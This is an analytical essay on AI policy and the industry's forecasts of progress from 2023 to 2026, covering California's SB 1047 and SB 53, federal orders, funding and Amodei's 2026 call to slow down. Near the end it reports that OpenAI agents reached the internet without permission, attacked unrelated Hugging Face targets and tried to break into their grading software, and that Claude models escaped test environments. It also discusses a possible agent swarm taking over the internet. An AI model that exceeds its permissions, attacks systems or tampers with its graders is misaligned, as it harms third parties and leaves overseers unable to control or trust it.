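Warnings of this kind had more effect on governments. At the end of May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the warning as his reason for proposing steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini, who recount this in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), object that he treated the warning as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed about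 whether human-level AI was coming at all.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, writing that the speed of AI's advance compelled the United States to lead. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They said that understanding and addressing the risks was urgent because AI was changing at a rapid and uncertain rate. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models.

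Officials cited the pace of AI in writing on both occasions, so their urgency in 2023 clearly followed a belief about pace. The open letters were probably not the main cause of that belief. Officials could try ChatGPT and GPT-4 themselves, and the same products had alarmed the signers. Parts of Biden's order also had little to do with pace. The White House had published principles on privacy and algorithmic discrimination in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

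### What SB 1047 required

Congress passed no comparable law, so the argument moved to California, home to most leading American AI companies. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed its main duties on developers of "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or models built by extensively retraining one of them.

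Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to shut it down completely. It also had to write a safety protocol, publish a version without trade secrets, and follow it. Before release it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight. In the last two cases, at least $500 million of damage also counted. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

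If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Legislators had already softened the bill. The June version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe and to answer to a new state division. The final version required "reasonable care" and dropped the division.

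In June 2024 the threshold was about ten times the computing power behind any existing model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The committee's staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. SB 1047 was therefore a law for future models, and its urgency depended on how soon they would arrive. If the computing power in the largest training runs grows g-fold a year, developers reach a threshold ten times higher after

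years = log 10 / log g

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this growth was four- to fivefold a year, which implies a wait of 17 to 20 months. If growth had slowed to a doubling each year, the wait would have been more than three years. A legislator who expected growth to stop altogether would have expected the law to apply to nobody.

### The argument over imminence

The committee's analysis quotes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The center argued that AI advances faster than lawmaking, so a government that waits for harm before writing rules will almost certainly be too late.

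Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They predicted that rejecting the bill would look even more like a mistake within a year, once the next generation of models was out. Investors had called such scenarios science fiction, and the professors replied that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. That reply is weak, because a company would have to pay auditors and lawyers every year even if no catastrophe ever came.

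Amodei gave a more specific timetable in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on behalf of Anthropic (2024). He put serious misuse of AI, in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, perhaps one to three years away. He thought the "key dilemma" of regulation was that fast progress makes rules urgent but also hard to write, because the methods for reducing risk change quickly too. He favored requiring companies to have a safety plan but letting them decide most of its contents. He thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs but was not certain.

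Most of the opponents' objections did not depend on whether AI was slowing down. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, while misinformation and discrimination were already doing damage. She also objected that SB 1047 relied on tests and official guidance that did not yet exist. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. Lofgren and OpenAI both warned that companies might leave California.

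In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This comes close to claiming that AI had reached a limit. But most of the harms listed in the bill involved people misusing a model, and a model doesn't need to learn by itself to give someone instructions for a cyberattack.

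Lofgren's point about testing was stronger. A duty to check for critical harm achieves little if nobody knows how to check, and Amodei partly conceded this when he described safety methods as closer to research problems than to established practice. Lofgren's point was an argument against detailed rules at that time, however fast AI was advancing.

### The veto

The bill passed the state senate 32 to 1 in May and the assembly 49 to 15 in late August (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). The technology industry lobbied intensely against it, according to Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024).

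Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, even though he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that AI capabilities were scaling at an impressive pace and that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to defining risk by a model's size, since a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous and the public would feel falsely secure. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about where its abilities were heading.

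The veto came six weeks before the first reports about Orion, so talk of a scaling wall cannot have influenced it. DeepSeek's models later gave some support to Newsom's objection to regulating models by size. By the company's own figures, V3's final training run cost about a twentieth of the bill's threshold, so SB 1047 would have covered neither V3 nor R1. This shows that a cost threshold can miss a strong model within months, though not that R1 was dangerous.

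### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, they wrote that the evidence of models adding to the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown since the draft. Anthropic had responded to the draft by urging the state to require companies to publish their safety practices, because powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026.

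Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | yes | yes |
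| Ability to shut the model down | required | not required |
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | forbidden | not forbidden |
| Yearly outside audit | from 2026 | none |
| Reports of safety incidents | within 72 hours | usually within 15 days |
| Largest penalty | 30% of the computing cost of training | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks and requires a state department to recommend updates to the law every year. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a response to the experts' recommendations and to the federal government's failure to act. Newsom gave the same two reasons in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) and said he hoped the law would serve as a blueprint for others.

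SB 53 keeps the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised a year earlier. The bigger change was that it demanded less, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered at least as much to Newsom as the evidence about AI's trajectory. He also signed the law seven weeks after GPT-5's disappointing launch, while commentators were saying that AI had stalled. Because SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, legislators could support it without believing that a catastrophe was near.

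### The cooler politics of 2025

The federal government, by contrast, was moving away from regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order as a barrier to innovation on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Like the signatories at Bletchley, Vance claimed that AI was speeding up, but he drew the opposite conclusion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.

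Internet Governance Project (2026), a blog on internet policy, describes two competing stories, one about AI escaping human control and the other about a race against China. Both assume that AI is progressing fast, so a change in policy after 2023 doesn't mean that beliefs about the pace changed.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this ban argued that fifty sets of state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China. Many opponents, including Republican governors, defended the states' right to protect children and consumers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, first negotiated a shorter ban and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, though the ban's supporters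 joined the majority only once they saw they had lost.

The speed of AI progress was a minor theme in that fight. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt because AI was advancing too fast for anyone to say what the world would need by then. But most senators gave reasons that didn't depend on whether AI was still improving.

After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote a post that bore on safety rules as well as chip exports. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he declared in the post, reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He meant forecasts of a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves all the others behind. He pointed out that the leading models had similar scores, that their makers kept overtaking one another and that models were becoming more specialised.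 He added that AI still could not set its own goals and needed people to prompt it and check its work. He welcomed all this because he thought five strong American competitors would be less likely than a monopoly to help a government censor people.

Sacks's post praised the models' strong improvement and warned that the situation could change, though it is often remembered as a slowdown claim. His evidence was about who was ahead, not how fast AI was improving, and METR's time horizons kept lengthening quickly over the following year. The post also came too early to rule out a take-off. *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off scenario, places it in 2027, so no model released in 2025 could have disproved that scenario.

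Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks, writing that the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks) was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes and disputes his remark. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* describes Washington as rapidly deciding that AGI was no longer a worry. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that preparing for powerful AI would come to seem less urgent.

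It is harder to find a rule that changed because of this mood. The administration had revoked Biden's order, tried to block state laws and published a deregulation plan before GPT-5 came out. As with the sale of H20 chips to China, the claim supported an existing policy.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, after Congress had declined a second time to ban them. The order told the Justice Department to sue states over their laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force. Trump's stated reasons were the cost of fifty different sets of state rules, laws that he said forced models to give ideologically biased answers, and the race with foreign adversaries. He also said the AI revolution was in its earliest days, which suggests he expected progress to continue.

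The European Union postponed part of its AI Act for different reasons. The European Commission said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to cut the cost of regulation. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It left in place the safety duties for the largest general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Officials who thought AI had stalled would more likely have relaxed those duties first.

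### Whether a slowdown makes rules needless

A writer in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2025 that AI progress was slowing and that rules based on forecasts of fast progress were the greater danger. Research fields usually follow an S-curve, with quick early gains that taper off. The writer borrowed an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. If the computing power needed for different tasks varies enormously, and most tasks lie near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, then each tenfold increase in computing power adds more new tasks than the last until AI reaches the middle, and fewer after that.

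The explanation is reasonable, but it predicts a slowdown only if AI has already passed the middle of its growth curve. City Journal offers only "preliminary evidence" that it has, and METR later found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling faster than before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Fisher and Severini discuss, had already argued that although each technology levels off, a new one usually takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. The move from larger pre-training runs to reasoning models fits this pattern, but one example is not enough to establish a general rule.

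City Journal also argues from cost, citing estimates that complying with existing rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion in total, and that a single federal reporting rule could take a business 1,140 hours. The dollar range is too wide to be very informative, and it includes data laws unrelated to frontier models. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 1,140 hours is about seven months of one employee's work. The cost argument is stronger against rules that apply to every small company using AI.

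A threshold also limits the harm if forecasts of AI progress are wrong. If developers had stopped building larger models in 2024, SB 1047 would have covered almost none of their models. The threshold doesn't help if spending keeps growing while models stop improving, because companies would then face rules for large models that are no more dangerous than the old ones.

Those who favour rules even if AI is slowing down also argue that present systems already do harm. A biased hiring tool, for example, would stay biased if progress slowed. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that concern about present harms shaped the European Union's AI Act. The same concern partly motivated Lofgren's opposition to SB 1047. Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticise predictions of both doom and abundance for making the future look settled and so narrowing the choices.

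The other reply is that laws take years. Nearly two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect on 1 January 2026. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR measured over the longer run, it grows about tenfold in that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and under the Commission's planned delay some of the main duties would start more than six and a half years later. Waiting is safe only if a slowdown lasts longer than it takes to write the rules, and the apparent slowdown of 2023 and early 2024 lasted about a year.

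Rules written early may need reworking, as the AI Act did when ChatGPT appeared. Because rules take a long time to prepare, there is good reason to begin with duties that will suit almost any future model, such as disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but less reason to fix technical requirements years in advance.

### The June 2026 order and ban

In 2026 the Trump administration intervened more forcefully than California had. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The reviewers would include the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying service. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Internet Governance Project has no doubt that the ability of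 Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws inspired the order.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a step the order had ruled out by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the ban applied there as well as abroad. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after 18 days.

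Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. She adds that the government had to use export law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI. Officials were responding to what two existing models could do, so they needed no forecast to act. But the pace of progress helps explain why they had no better tool than export law. Less than a year earlier, White House advisers were dismissing the idea that AGI was imminent. They may have been right about that and still underestimated how soon a much narrower ability would worry them.

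The episode also partly tests the predictions made about SB 1047. Amodei had estimated in August 2024 that serious misuse was one to three years away, and the ban came 22 months later. His forecast about cyber abilities was roughly right, though his own company had built the models that made it so. The industry coalition had called serious damage from a cyberattack, among other harms, theoretical. The ban shows that officials now took the possibility seriously enough to cut off a leading product, but not that such damage had occurred.

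Critics of the June order argued that its review was voluntary in name only, since no large company would risk refusing a government that could retaliate. They also complained that the tests would be classified, with no written criteria and no appeal. SB 1047 would have given developers a published definition of the harms to avoid and let the attorney general sue those who broke the rules. Anthropic, which lost two of its best models for 18 days, was one of the few developers that had told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

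## How OpenAI and Anthropic use forecasts of rapid progress

Amodei advised Governor Newsom on when to expect serious misuse of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also make forecasts to investors and business partners, who pay more if they believe them. Both companies have had to raise money years before they could earn it, so forecasts of fast progress help them raise funds, whether or not their leaders are sincere.

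### Anthropic's 2023 pitch

In April 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic released its first chatbot, TechCrunch obtained a slide deck the company had prepared for investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on "Claude-Next", a model meant to be ten times as capable as the best then available. The deck forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

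The claim about catching up matters because the value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a company earns a profit P in each year that it stays ahead and nothing once its rivals draw level. If investors require a yearly return of r, a lead of n years is worth

value = P × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / r

At a 10% discount rate, a lead that earns P a year is worth 0.9P if it lasts one year, 6.1P if it lasts ten and 10P if it is permanent. The forecast also gave investors a deadline. If it was right, anyone who waited until 2027 to invest would be too late.

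Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and that autumn Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. The deck probably wasn't the main reason. Investors had watched ChatGPT become popular, and Amazon and Google also gained a large customer for their data centres.

The forecast has looked doubtful since Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026. A defender of the forecast could reply that the deck's "subsequent cycles" have barely begun.

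### OpenAI's funding and data centres

OpenAI has made the same kind of bet with more money. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and $122 billion in March 2026 at $852 billion. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with the investment firm SoftBank and the software company Oracle to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. By November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of about $175 billion a year.

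Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Altman expected yearly revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Revenue would have to grow 58% a year to go from $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual rate at the end of 2025, to $200 billion five years later. OpenAI's commitments make sense only if revenue grows about that fast, so its suppliers and lenders are also relying on its forecast.

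Amodei mocked this kind of spending in an interview with Fortune, asking, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" and adding that some people were trying. Anthropic later made commitments more than half as large.

### What Anthropic told the stock market

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its plan to go public on 1 June 2026. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The essay also urged an industry-wide pause. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a month earlier Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, had put the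 chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

The public filing followed on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to rivals without it. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

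Risk warnings take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

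These warnings may not show what Anthropic's leaders believe. American law makes a company liable to investors for important false statements or omissions in such a filing, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. Mills calls the warnings unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as routine. Both readings are possible, because the warnings go further than any other company's but not as far as Amodei's own statements, which have put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

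Anthropic has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing power by Mills's account and $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments equal at least 11 years of current revenue. Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past and could overestimate them in future. If progress or sales slowed sharply, the company would be in financial trouble, because customers can cut their use quickly while some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand.

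Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company first set a price range of $70 to $78, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed just over $97 on the first day, while American indices were at seven-month lows. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a 17% first-day gain, which implies an offer price of about $83, above the original range. The share price doesn't show how many buyers believed in recursive self-improvement and how many simply liked the revenue growth.

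### The price of declaring AGI

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft attached financial consequences to a claim about AI progress. Microsoft invested $1 billion, but its licence covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built AGI. The clause was meant to stop an investor from controlling such a system for profit.

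The arrangement let OpenAI cut Microsoft off from its newest models by declaring AGI, so Microsoft had reason to insist that AGI was far away. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed the idea of a company announcing its own AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He suggested using much faster economic growth as the test instead.

The companies had already tried to make the definition of AGI harder to dispute. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors, regardless of the systems' other abilities.

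In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

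OpenAI was still reportedly paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would continue until the panel confirmed AGI. On 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, 20% is $2.6 billion, and the amount would rise with sales. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. This history suggests that when a large, definite sum depends on a claim about progress, neither side trusts the other to judge the claim. Investors who buy shares based on a forecast have no such panel to judge whether it came true.

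### The automated researcher

OpenAI made its most specific forecast in October 2025, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and doing more advanced research by March 2028. The Information singled out the statement for its precision.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

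OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged whether it had met it. Based on its own data, "intern" seems a generous description. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved.

A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. The median researcher's daily use had risen to $2,400. Agents now completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, but success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

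Such uneven progress limits how much research as a whole speeds up. If agents do a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do half the work ten times faster, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. If they do 90% of it ten times faster, research goes 5.3 times as fast. OpenAI also warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck, and that computing power may too. The 2028 goal therefore depends mostly on the tasks agents still do poorly, such as choosing what to study. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that self-improvement will lead to the runaway progress that many AI researchers expect.

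The goal is useful to OpenAI even if it proves too early. OpenAI can use it to show recruits and investors what their work and money are for, and to support its request that governments require every company to track such progress publicly. But OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, which is awkward to admit to investors.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

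In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the risks of what he calls powerful AI. He means systems that are more capable than Nobel prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies running at once would be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought this could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. He feared that such systems might escape control, help terrorists make biological weapons, help governments or companies seize power, and put many people out of work.

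He still argued that stopping, or even slowing down substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stops, others will build it almost as soon. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. Democracies could deny their rivals chips and chip-making machines, then use part of the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully.

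The claim about companies has some support, since no leading laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter. The claim about countries is harder to reconcile with Amodei's own remedy, export controls. He thinks they can work because very few factories make advanced chips, but that would also make it easier to check whether anyone was breaking an agreement to slow down. Amodei's best reply is that an agreement, unlike export controls, also needs China's consent.

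The essay also justifies Anthropic's existence. If powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, a company that worries about it can build it in good conscience, and investors can fund it. The same worries would be a reason to stop if a halt were workable. Anthropic's June request for a pause is consistent with the essay's argument only because it was addressed to the whole industry. Amodei returned to the question of a pause in another essay in September 2026.

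### Companies funded on doubts about scaling

Some founders have raised money by predicting that the leading companies' method will stall. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. Without a product, it raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In November 2025 he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought current methods would keep improving for some time and then stall, and that systems that could learn as well as people were 5 to 20 years away.

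Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025. He had argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because predicting words teaches them too little about the physical world. His Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, works on "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how a situation will change. These models predict a compressed summary of what happens next and ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion and was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money.

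Both founders claim that their rivals are slowing down and are optimistic about their own prospects. Together their two companies raised about $4 billion, 3% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026 alone. A company that believes in scaling needs far more money to try it, so the gap doesn't show that investors thought scaling was 30 times more likely to work. The founders' reputations also matter a great deal to investors. Safe Superintelligence raised its first billion two months before Sutskever said publicly that pre-training had plateaued.

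### Whether the forecasts are marketing

Critics often say that warnings about all-powerful AI are advertisements, since only an impressive product could be so dangerous. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* calls Anthropic's essays "marketing gold". Comparing past forecasts with what happened can partly test this criticism.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
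|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: a model ten times as capable as the best of the day | late 2024 | no agreed way to measure it; the larger Claude 3.5 Opus never came out |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | still open |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | more than 80% at Anthropic itself in June 2026 |
| Pachocki, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | met, by OpenAI's own measure |
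| Anthropic's projection for investors: break-even | 2028 | positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 |

The technical forecasts tend to come true late or only in part, which fits Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Amodei's code forecast was wrong about the date, but people who thought it absurd in March 2025 were further off.

Anthropic's business forecast, by contrast, was too pessimistic. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company expected an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, about two years earlier than it had projected. Revenue then grew 45% in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. Mowshowitz still called the growth "not good", which shows how much investors had come to expect.

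Revenue supports the claim that AI is already useful and improving quickly. It is little evidence either way about recursive self-improvement, because customers pay for today's coding tools whether or not a model will train its successor by 2028. At the top of its first price range, Anthropic was valued at about 21 times its annualized revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for future growth.

The warnings have also done Anthropic some harm. Its filing lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business, and calling its own products dangerous gives governments a reason to restrict them. A forecast or figure that hurts the company publishing it is the best evidence of sincerity. For example, OpenAI admitted that its agents fail at three-quarters of one important kind of coding task while it was trying to persuade people that it will automate research within 16 months.

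## The September 2026 call to slow down

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. On Saturday 12 September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Several of his biggest rivals agreed with him within days. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, Amodei and these rivals ran the companies that would have to slow down.

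### The incidents of the summer

During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. The agents went after targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. They also tried to break into the software that graded their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

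Other companies had milder incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned publicly and warned of disaster. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, described a surge of outrage among the public and in Congress. The public was therefore already alarmed when the essay came out, so the essay's own effect is hard to measure.

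### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's time horizons and the Epoch index both supported the claim about speed in November, but neither shows how much of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research.

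His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could build a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he arrived at six to twelve months. At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve, but this measure can't show whether that would be enough to take over the internet. His window runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

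He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask how the extra time would be used, though it depends on researchers using it as he hopes.

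Amodei called his proposal "pacing" and said that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. It had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

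Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making machines to China. He wanted tougher action against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries. These requests fit his January argument that democracies could use a lead over China to develop AI more carefully. The government restricted remote access in November, but the Megaspeed scandal explains the timing of that rule better than his essay does. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models.

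### Who agreed, and what agreement cost

The same day, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and he promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centres, so he had some reason to be friendly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger.

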